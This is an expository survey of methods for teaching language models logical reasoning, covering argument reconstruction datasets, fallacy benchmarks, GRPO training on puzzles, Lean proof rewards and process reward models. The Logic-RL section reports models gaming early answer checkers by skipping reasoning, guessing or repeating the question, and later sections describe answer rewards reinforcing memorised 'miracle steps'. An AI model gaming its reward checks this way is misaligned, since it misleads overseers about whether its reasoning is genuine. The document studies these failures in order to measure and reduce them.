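Validity is also easy to obtain. Given any premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and any conclusion $C$, it is enough to add one more premise:

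$$(P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n) \rightarrow C$$

"The moon is round, so taxes should fall" becomes valid with the premise "if the moon is round, taxes should fall". GAAR's templates for induction, abduction and analogy all include a connecting premise of this kind. In step 4, before the solver runs, Ryu and colleagues also instruct the model to add any premise the proof still needs. The solver's approval is therefore very weak evidence that the original argument was good, since anyone who disputed the argument can now dispute the connecting premise instead.

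Moving the dispute to a premise can still be useful, because it gives a critic a specific sentence to reject. For example, one argument against compulsory vaccination appeals to authority. The engine turns that appeal into the premise that if a certain doctor said something, the policy should be rejected, which makes the weakness obvious.

There is also some evidence that models judge arguments better one premise at a time. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu and colleagues had models rate the factual accuracy of criticisms in peer reviews, either as a whole or premise by premise. They measured agreement with human experts with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating premise by premise raised kappa from 0.12 to 0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.

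However, most of those premises could be checked against the paper under review. The scoring also gave no weight to trivially true premises, which often included the connecting ones. In an argument about ethics, the connecting premise is often the most controversial part, and there is no paper to check it against.

A connecting premise can also make a strong argument look bad. When a doctor infers measles from a rash and a fever, the template adds the premise "if the child has a rash and a fever, the child has measles". This premise is false because other illnesses cause both. Adding it turns a strong inductive argument into a valid but unsound deductive one. The template would be better if it put "probably" in both the premise and the conclusion.

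For some arguments, validity depends on how someone classifies them. One example is the argument that if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about morality, and since they do disagree, there are no such absolutes. As a deduction, this is a formal fallacy, and GAAR leaves it invalid. But it could also be an abduction, with the absence of moral absolutes offered as the best explanation of the disagreement, and then the template would add a connecting premise and make it valid. The intended label was known here because a model had inserted the fallacy deliberately, but it wouldn't be known for an argument found in a newspaper.

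### Several reconstructions of one text

People also disagree about which premises an author left out. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes (arguments with unstated parts) and separates annotators' mistakes from genuine disagreement. A tweet's argument can be reconstructed in several ways, and annotators may reasonably disagree about which reconstruction is soundest.

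When a dataset has only one reference answer per text, other good answers count as mistakes. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to recover the premises or conclusions of arguments in three encyclopedia articles on ethics. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous items.

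Much of the shortfall came from the format. If the reference answer joined two claims in one sentence and the model listed them separately, the model could score zero. When Kierans and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list, its score on recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A model had also drafted the reference answers, and experts rejected about a third of them on review.

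Instead of training a model to imitate a reference reconstruction, developers could reward it for any faithful one. Ryu and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it, because it needs a sufficiently reliable evaluator.

Another approach is to train on contrasts between good and damaged reconstructions. DebateLab@KIT's *syncIAL🍏* is a collection of debates written by language models and stored as argument maps, which are diagrams of which claims support or attack which. The group proposes training models to repair a flawed map, or to prefer the original map to a shuffled copy. No one has to label these examples by hand because a program damages the maps, but a shuffled map may be too easy to spot.

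*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) creates a subtler contrast by having a model write both helpful missing premises and unhelpful ones, which leave the claim unsupported or contradict it.

### Training on reconstructions

Earlier reconstruction datasets avoided most of these difficulties by using simpler arguments. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained their DeepA2 system on AAAC, a set of arguments that a program built from symbolic inferences. EntailmentBank, by Bhavana Dalvi and colleagues, draws on question-answering data. In each example, a model receives a conclusion and a set of sentences, and has to find the premises and connect them. In both datasets the arguments are a few sentences long, deductive and free of fallacies.

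Ryu and colleagues used GAAR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to build a more varied dataset called Arguinas. It contains 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. The arguments come from a debating handbook, the debate site procon.org, a *New York Times* column, a collection of persuasive texts, and language models. They average 269 words and 8.15 premises, of which about 41% are implicit. The newspaper arguments are longer than the model-written ones but have fewer premises, which suggests that people use more rhetoric than models do.

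The main experiment used base models, which have had pretraining but little practice in following instructions. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reconstructions and then on one of seven tasks that involve assessing arguments. For comparison, they trained other copies on the task alone, for the same total number of steps. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, as accuracy or F1 in percent:

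| Task | Task only | AAAC first | EntailmentBank first | Arguinas first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalArg (is a legal argument correct?) | 54.70 | 61.63 | 61.24 | 62.87 |
| ReClor (multiple-choice reasoning questions) | 84.48 | 84.70 | 84.05 | 85.43 |
| ArgRC (which unstated premise fits?) | 91.67 | 90.68 | 90.63 | 92.63 |
| ArgsNovel (does the conclusion add anything new?) | 53.05 | 49.85 | 45.98 | 53.39 |
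| WebisCMV20 (argument quality) | 53.30 | 51.46 | 50.22 | 56.70 |
| WebisArgQuality20 (argument quality) | 34.97 | 37.67 | 38.96 | 37.77 |
| UKPConvArg2 (argument quality) | 92.49 | 92.12 | 91.40 | 92.86 |

Arguinas helped on every task, but often only slightly. The gain on ReClor was about five more correct answers out of 500 test questions. The gain on LegalArg was much larger, but that test has only 98 items, and AAAC's simple synthetic arguments produced most of the same improvement.

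The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base gained more, and five of its seven gains were statistically significant. Its ReClor score rose from 74.13 to 78.98, but training on the Arguinas texts without their reconstructions raised it to 78.28. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the texts rather than from learning to reconstruct their arguments. On LegalArg, the texts alone raised the score only from 47.24 to 48.60, while the reconstructions raised it to 58.52.

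Ryu and colleagues also trained models that already followed instructions, this time without any training on the tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved on five tasks but fell from 65.42 to 61.75 on LegalArg and from 81.30 to 81.05 on ReClor. Its LegalArg score before this training was already higher than the best score of either Qwen base model. The method may therefore help less when a model has already had a lot of other training.

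Training on Arguinas also taught validity better than faithfulness. The trained Qwen3-8B-Base produced valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B answering without extended reasoning. But the ordinary model won 64.0% of faithfulness comparisons, excluding ties.

Among training subsets of equal size, human-written arguments helped most, though a half-and-half mixture with model-written ones did almost as well. Long arguments and arguments with many premises lowered the scores, probably because most of the test arguments are short.

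Including fallacious arguments, which made up 9.2% of the training set, also lowered the scores, so Ryu and colleagues left them out of the main experiments. They explain that the test tasks mostly contain arguments designed to be free of fallacies. If so, fallacious examples may still help teach a model to catch bad arguments, and synthetic logic datasets included such negative examples by design.

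### Datasets of fallacies

Researchers have built several datasets of fallacies, but the labels are less dependable than a checker's. In *Logical Fallacy Detection*, Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) introduced LOGIC, a dataset of 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quiz websites for students. They also labelled 1,079 examples from news articles about climate change. Their best classifier scored 58.77 on the quiz examples but only 27.23 on the articles without further training, which suggests that learning from textbook fallacies is poor preparation for detecting real ones.

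Each example in LOGIC has one label, even when several fit. In one, the speaker complains about Richmond's drivers and then asks why everybody in big cities drives so badly. The label is "ad hominem" (an attack on a person), but the example is also a hasty generalisation. Some categories also combine different fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) points out that "intentional fallacy" covers both shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts, which have quite different structures.

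One label in LOGIC favors one side of a moral dispute. The labeled argument is that killing innocent human beings is immoral, fetuses are innocent human beings, and therefore killing fetuses is immoral. Its label is equivocation, a shift in the meaning of a word. But the argument is valid as written, and it equivocates only if "human being" changes meaning between the premises, which opponents of abortion would deny.

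In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) relabelled 200 texts from LOGIC and other datasets, allowing several correct answers for the same passage. Only 71.5% of the texts received a label similar to the original. The work took 130 person-hours. Even so, when four other people labelled 20 of the texts, their average F1 was 0.749 for whether a passage was fallacious but only 0.186 for the exact type.

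Part of the difficulty may come from the definition. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition makes every inductive argument a fallacy, including the doctor's diagnosis of measles.

In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025) kept two experts' labels separate instead of forcing them to agree. The experts spent about 380 person-hours marking 11,064 passages in 1,440 Italian social media posts, using 20 types of fallacy. Even after they discussed their differences and corrected mistakes, their agreement was only 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

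Just over half of the marked passages are loaded language, appeals to emotion or name-calling. A model trained on these labels would get more practice noticing emotive wording than checking whether a conclusion follows.

The hardest examples to find are good arguments that resemble fallacies. The LOGIC dataset has no good arguments, so *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) took them from SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions. A model could do well on the resulting test just by noticing the difference in style between the two datasets.

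In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) found a similar gap in datasets with their own non-fallacious examples. Citing a talk-show host on climate science follows the same pattern as citing a climatologist, but the first is a fallacious appeal to authority and the second is reasonable. Among 183 non-fallacious items from four datasets, annotators found only three that reasonably used the pattern of one of the fallacies being tested.

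Singh and colleagues had a model write the missing arguments for eight types of fallacy. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a dataset of crowd workers' comments, wrongly flagged 16.6% of that dataset's non-fallacious items as fallacious, compared with 58.9% of the non-fallacious arguments the model wrote.

To rule out that machine-written arguments are simply harder to classify, Singh and colleagues also wrote arguments on the same topics that used a different pattern from the original fallacy. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new pattern, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise patterns of argument but not when their use is legitimate. Three general-purpose language models not trained on these datasets showed the same tendency.

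Training data for fallacy detection need matched pairs of arguments that have the same form but differ in whether that form is used legitimately. Labelling them takes knowledge of the subject as well as of logic, because the form of an appeal to authority doesn't show whether the person cited is a climatologist or a talk-show host.

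## Rewarding what a program can check

Fine-tuning on proofs or reconstructions requires a person or program to write the reasoning that the model imitates. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only problems whose answers a program can check, because the model writes its own reasoning. Preparing this data takes much less work, but the reward doesn't depend directly on whether the reasoning is valid.

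### One update, step by step

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, give the standard formula. If the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, the advantage of that attempt is

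$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take this puzzle:

> On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Anna says that Ben is a knave. Ben says that they are both knights. What are they?

Anna is a knight and Ben is a knave. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

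$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage.

Suppose one correct attempt argues that if Anna were lying, Ben would be a knight, so his claim that both are knights would have to be true, which is impossible if Anna is lying. The other says that Ben sounds boastful, that boastful people lie, and that Anna must therefore be right about him. Both attempts get +1.73, so the algorithm reinforces the remark about boastful people exactly as much as the valid argument. An attempt that reasons perfectly but swaps the two names in its last line gets −0.58 on every step, including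 the valid ones.

The puzzle has four possible answers, so two correct attempts out of eight is also what a model would average by guessing.

An attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. A lone correct attempt gets +2.65 in a group of eight and +3.87 in a group of sixteen. Lone successes come mostly from problems that are very hard for the model, where a right answer is more likely to be luck, so the largest advantages can go to the least trustworthy reasoning. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

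### What the problems have to be like

Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only sometimes. If it succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is 90% when $p$ is 0.25 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01, so most of the computing time used on very hard problems is wasted.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, dealt with this by writing generators with adjustable difficulty for logic puzzles such as Sudoku and ciphers. They set the upper limit at the hardest level where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini still solved a puzzle at least once in ten attempts, and the lower limit at the easiest level where ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. They also made an easier version for a 7-billion-parameter model, but it still never earned a reward on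 eight of the 35 kinds of puzzle, so they removed those eight.

Some systems discard uninformative groups during training. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Apriel-Reasoner*, with a mixture of five subjects in which logic puzzles make up 15% of the attempts. They point out that harder subjects lose more groups, so the model learns from less material in those subjects than the planned mixture suggests.

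Answers also need to be hard to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on one attempt in five, is always right when it does, and guesses the rest of the time. On true/false questions, half the guesses are right, so 60% of all attempts earn a reward, and two thirds of those are guesses. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, random guesses almost never succeed, so nearly every rewarded attempt is sound. Sound attempts also get a stronger training signal, with an expected advantage of about 2 on the numerical question, compared with 0.82 on the true/false one.

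*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found this pattern when models had to say which of two responses was better. They often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation. On mathematics problems with many possible answers, they rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) similarly reports that correct true/false verdicts often came without a correct chain of reasoning that a program could follow.

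Guessing is a problem for logic training data, because the usual labels are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", and a guess is right a third of the time. Puzzles can have many more possible answers. A knights-and-knaves puzzle with seven islanders has 128 possible assignments, and only one is correct.

A model may also remember an answer that would be hard to guess. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a small model answer competition problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Many of these answers were numbers up to 999 or algebraic expressions, so guessing is a poor explanation, and Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributed significantly. Newly generated puzzles help because nobody has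 published their answers.

Finally, the checker has to be reliable, because the model will learn to exploit any gap in it. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles and asked it to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. With their early checkers, the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or repeated the question in place of reasoning.

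They responded with stricter format rules. A response now earned 1 point for the right format and lost 1 for the wrong one. It earned another 2 points for a completely correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 if the program couldn't find an answer. Xie and colleagues call the result nearly unhackable. That may be true of the format and the answer, but a response containing the remark about boastful people would still get full marks.

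### What training on puzzles achieved

Xie and colleagues trained their model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, each with three to seven islanders. Its average score on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight, which were not in the training data, its score rose from 1% to 67%. Its responses also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 as it began to check its work and explore alternatives, which no training example had demonstrated.

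Puzzle training can improve a model's mathematics. The model's score on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose by 125%, and its score on the easier AMC rose by 38%. These are relative gains, and the starting AIME score was probably low, since Liu and colleagues measured a closely related model at 6.3% on the 2024 AIME.

SynLogic covers many kinds of puzzle, each with its own handwritten generator and checker. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) automated that work. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as graph colouring and modal logic, and had it write eight programs for each. Every program generates problems at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. A model then reviewed the code and the wording of the questions, and they dropped programs whose problems didn't become harder at higher levels, often because the problems were trivial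 or impossible, leaving 418 programs.

| | Logic-RL | SynLogic (7B) | SynLogic (32B) | ReSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of problem | 1 | 27 | 35 | 418 |
| Training problems | under 5,000 | about 16,000 | about 33,000 | about 16,000 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | not given | 3.8 → 8.0 | 3.3 → 25.5 | 11.2 → 14.3 |
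| AIME | up 125% (relative) | 0.3 → 10.0 | 4.5 → 19.6 | 9.8 → 14.0 |

Liu and colleagues started from base models, which makes the SynLogic gains look larger than they are. Base models do badly on tests partly because they don't follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had ordinary instruction training, scores higher than the 7B SynLogic model on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (12.4 to 8.0) and on MATH 500, a set of competition problems (76.4 to 71.8).

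The 32B SynLogic model is better evidence. It scored 25.5 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, while the instruction-trained model of the same size scored 17.5 and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.2. But on AIME, the SynLogic model scored 19.6, far below the Qwen model's 72.6. Training on logic puzzles evidently helps with mathematics, but it doesn't replace training on mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also tested adding puzzles to other training. They trained one 32B model on mathematics and programming, and another on the same subjects plus puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding puzzles raised the score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard from 18.5 to 28.6. The AIME score rose only from 34.5 to 35.8, and the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 55.2 to 57.5. So the puzzles mostly improved logic, without making the model worse at mathematics or programming.

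ReSyn started from an instruction-trained model, so its gains are less likely to come from learning the format. It raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, an easier collection of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.3 to 91.4. Many of ReSyn's topics came from BIG-Bench Hard, which may have helped on that test. On the harder collection, the trained model scored 14.3, only slightly above the 13.1 it would get by always giving the most common answer to each kind of task.

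He and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. The trained model scored 68.8 on BIG-Bench Hard when Claude solved each problem in words and its answer was used as the key. The score was 74.9 when Claude wrote a program to compute the answer, and 75.2 when it wrote a program to check answers. Almost all the benefit therefore came from using code at all, although He and colleagues stress that checking is easier than solving. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the three methods were within 0.4 points of one another.

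Using more kinds of problem also helped, though not consistently. With about 16,000 problems in each case, the score on BIG-Bench Hard was 71.2 with 25 kinds of problem, 69.9 with 100, and 75.2 with 400.

### Do answer rewards improve the reasoning?

All these results are based on final answers, and researchers dispute whether the reasoning behind those answers also improves. The dispute began when Yue and colleagues compared models using pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. They found that models trained with answer rewards do better than the original models when K is 1, but that the original models catch up as K grows and sometimes overtake them. They concluded that the training teaches no new reasoning and only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

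Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that Pass@K gives credit for lucky answers. They also have a mathematical argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is then

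$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

With a large group of attempts and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

If sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning ($\alpha > \beta$), sound attempts get a positive advantage on average and unsound attempts get a negative one. This holds even for true/false questions, where the expected advantages in the earlier example are +0.82 for sound attempts and −0.20 for unsound ones. A lucky guess still gets a positive advantage, but the negative advantages from wrong guesses outweigh it.

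However, the result concerns unsound reasoning as a whole, and some kinds may reach the right answer very often. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right 60% of the time when it works through the steps, because it makes slips, but 90% of the time when it jumps to a remembered answer. Rewarding correct answers will then favour jumping to the answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. Their theorem also covers only the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

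To measure the effect, they counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answer rewards. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times for each attempt, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the trained model scored clearly higher at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is especially informative because it came out after the original model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was less clear, and on one with many physics questions there was no improvement.

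Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Mang and colleagues studied such flaws by training Qwen3-4B with rewards for correct answers and having four annotators read solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The most common fault, found in 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64. In 21, which they call "miracle steps", the correct result suddenly appeared after a confused or failed derivation. When the model answered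 these problems without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers in 83% of miracle-step cases and 63% of the others.

The model produced at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts for only 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, 31.2 points below its score when only the answer had to be correct. A second model, rewarded by a grader that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem, reached 62.6%.

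This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, who compared a model before and after training on answers and found better reasoning afterwards. Mang and colleagues instead compared answer rewards with a more demanding reward and found that answer rewards leave much more bad reasoning in place.

More recent measurements also suggest partial improvement. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* examined 1,768 correct answers from a model trained on synthetic logic with answer rewards alone. The premises entailed 94.6% of the steps, and the earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4% of responses. Those rates are good for a model that had no feedback on its steps, but the responses averaged about 50 steps, so a typical one contained two or three that didn't follow. A model trained to imitate correct proofs did better on both measures, at 98.2% and 97.7%.

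*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers made consecutive steps fit together better in solutions to school word problems, but warns that steps can fit together without the whole solution being valid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues that this training changes which outputs a model is likely to produce, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

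The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at each token and made it answer immediately. If its final answer is already likely near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning isn't affecting it. They also gave another model the reasoning with the answer removed, and tested whether it reached the same answer with and without seeing the question. If it didn't, the reasoning was too vague to support the answer on its own.

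Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 tasks, and its clarity fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. So these tasks probably didn't need written reasoning, and the reward did not encourage the model to keep it informative. A small amount of fine-tuning on good worked solutions beforehand raised both measures, as did including the measures in the reward.

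Tests of proof writing set a stricter standard. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that on one set of proof-writing problems, nearly all models scored close to zero under strict marking, except Gemini 3.1 with 44% and GPT-5.2 with 12%. The result shows that a model can be very good at reaching answers and still be unable to write a proof that passes every check. It doesn't isolate the effect of answer rewards, because these models have had many kinds of training.

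### Rewarding a proof

A program can check a whole derivation if the model writes it in a formal language. The most widely used system for this in AI research is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Its user states the assumptions and the theorem in exact notation and then supplies a proof. For example, here is the argument that all members may vote, Sam is a member, and therefore Sam may vote:

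```
axiom Person : Type
axiom Sam : Person
axiom Member : Person → Prop
axiom MayVote : Person → Prop

axiom rule : ∀ x, Member x → MayVote x
axiom samIsMember : Member Sam

theorem samMayVote : MayVote Sam := rule Sam samIsMember
```

The first four lines introduce people, Sam, and the properties of being a member and being allowed to vote. `rule` is the assumption that for every x, if x is a member, x may vote. The proof is the last few words. Applying the rule to Sam gives "if Sam is a member, Sam may vote", and `samIsMember` supplies the condition. Lean checks that each piece has exactly the form that the next one requires. It would reject the proof if the condition were left out, or replaced with a fact about someone else or a remark about boastful people.

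Developers can therefore use the result of Lean's proof check as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several mathematical systems trained this way. Kimina Prover receives a simple reward for each proof that passes this check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first breaks difficult theorems into smaller goals.

A single verdict on a long proof gives the model little information about where it went wrong. Lean can supply more, because most Lean proofs consist of commands called tactics, each of which carries out part of the argument. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewarded individual tactics as well as the complete proof, which provided process supervision without human labellers or a process reward model. The model improved faster and reached a higher final score than it did with a reward for complete proofs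 only, where progress levelled off early.

By late 2026, a machine-checked proof had settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

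Training a model on Lean's verdicts doesn't teach it to judge proofs itself. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well models could tell correct Lean proofs from faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, scoring 70.1% when it judged proofs one at a time. Models built to write Lean proofs did worst, below even models trained on preference data with no particular training in Lean. The paper attributes this to the specialists having learned to produce correct proofs without ever having to find an error.

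### Checking proofs about ordinary sentences

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) applies Lean to logic problems written in English. AI tools first translate the premises and the question into Lean. The model then writes a case for each possible verdict: the statement is true, it is false, or the premises leave it open. If the model claims that the statement is provably true or false, it must include a Lean proof. It then gives its final answer.

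An answer of "unknown" has no proof for Lean to check. When Lean rejects a proof, that shows only that this attempt failed, and another proof might exist.

The whole response earns a reward for a correct answer in the right format, as in ordinary GRPO. Each case also earns its own reward, which depends on whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict, the proof and the final answer agree. If the model correctly says that a statement is true but its proof fails, the case for "true" gets credit for the verdict and nothing for the proof or for consistency. The algorithm compares each case with the same case in the model's other attempts and applies the resulting advantage only to that case's tokens. A correct answer with a failed proof therefore earns less than one with a valid proof, though nothing checks the English reasoning around the proof.

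During testing, the model can also revise a rejected proof up to three times, using Lean's error messages. Chen and colleagues trained on 5,976 problems and tested on 1,700 from six logic benchmarks, with these average accuracies:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.00 | 76.70 | 56.50 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.70 | 81.03 | 61.06 |
| VeriLogic | 96.53 | 90.44 | 67.39 |

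Further tests on Qwen3-8B suggest that the proof reward accounted for only a small part of this. The largest gain came before any training, when giving the model the Lean translation of each problem raised its accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00%. Training with GRPO raised that to 92.70%, but training with random rewards reached 91.94%, so rewarding the right answers added less than a point. The separate rewards for each case, including the one for valid proofs, added about another point, bringing accuracy to 93.67%. The remaining 2.86 points came from letting the trained model revise its proofs during the test. When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, VeriLogic beat the best alternative by less than a point on average.

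The test problems were also unusually favourable. Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if Lean could read its translation. If the official answer was "true" or "false", they also required a proof of that answer, accepted by Lean. The proof requirement removes translations that fail to support the official answer, which may partly explain why reading the translation helped so much. Nobody could apply this requirement to a new problem, because it depends on knowing the answer.

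### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the proof it receives, and it has no access to the English text. Suppose the original argument was this:

> Only members may vote.
> Sam is a member.
> Therefore, Sam may vote.

The argument is invalid. The first premise means that anyone who may vote is a member, and Sam could be a member who is too young to vote. The right label is "unknown". But a translator that reads "only members" as "all members" will produce the Lean code shown earlier, and Lean will accept the proof because every step is correct, even though the English premises don't support the conclusion.

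The correct translation reverses the rule:

```
axiom rule : ∀ x, MayVote x → Member x
```

Lean would now reject the proof, because the rule needs the premise that Sam may vote and the proof supplies only that he is a member.

If the translation is wrong and the reward comes from Lean, the model earns credit for proving something that doesn't follow. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns about this kind of mismatch between the intended meaning and the formal statement. A translation error can also make the premises contradict one another. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the model could prove both that Sam may vote and that he may not.

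More feedback from Lean doesn't solve this. In VeriLogic, repeated repairs raised the share of translations that passed Lean's checks from 58.0% to 99.6%, but both versions of the voting rule would pass those checks. Chen and colleagues say that a checked proof does not show that the premises were translated faithfully.

The danger is smaller for a well-known conjecture, because its formal statement is short relative to the proof and many experts can check it against the original. Each everyday argument has its own premises, so somebody has to check each new translation.

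## Labelling and rewarding individual reasoning steps

Lean can check every step of an argument, but only after someone has translated the argument into its language. For reasoning in ordinary prose, labels on individual steps have to come from people, other models, or some indirect sign that a step is good. Developers use these labels to train a process reward model, which reads a solution and scores each step. They can use the scores to help pick the best of several solutions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. Most of this research concerns mathematics, where checking final answers against an answer key costs much less than labelling steps.

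### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained one to imitate human-written worked solutions, which is a form of process supervision, and the other on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They then had each version attempt every test problem 96 times and selected an attempt by majority vote or with a reward model.

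To train one of the reward models, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Annotators also checked solutions to 200 problems that each system had answered correctly for bad steps.

| Training | Attempt chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
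| Right answers only | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but imitating human solutions led to far fewer reasoning errors. The step labels added little. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions in 200, which is smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

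The reward model trained on answers had apparently also learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the final answer itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning may lead to a highly rated result more often.

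### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH collection.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. To get a positive label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A step that met these requirements but made no progress was labelled neutral. A true statement that relied on a long, unshown calculation could get a negative label because it was hard to verify.

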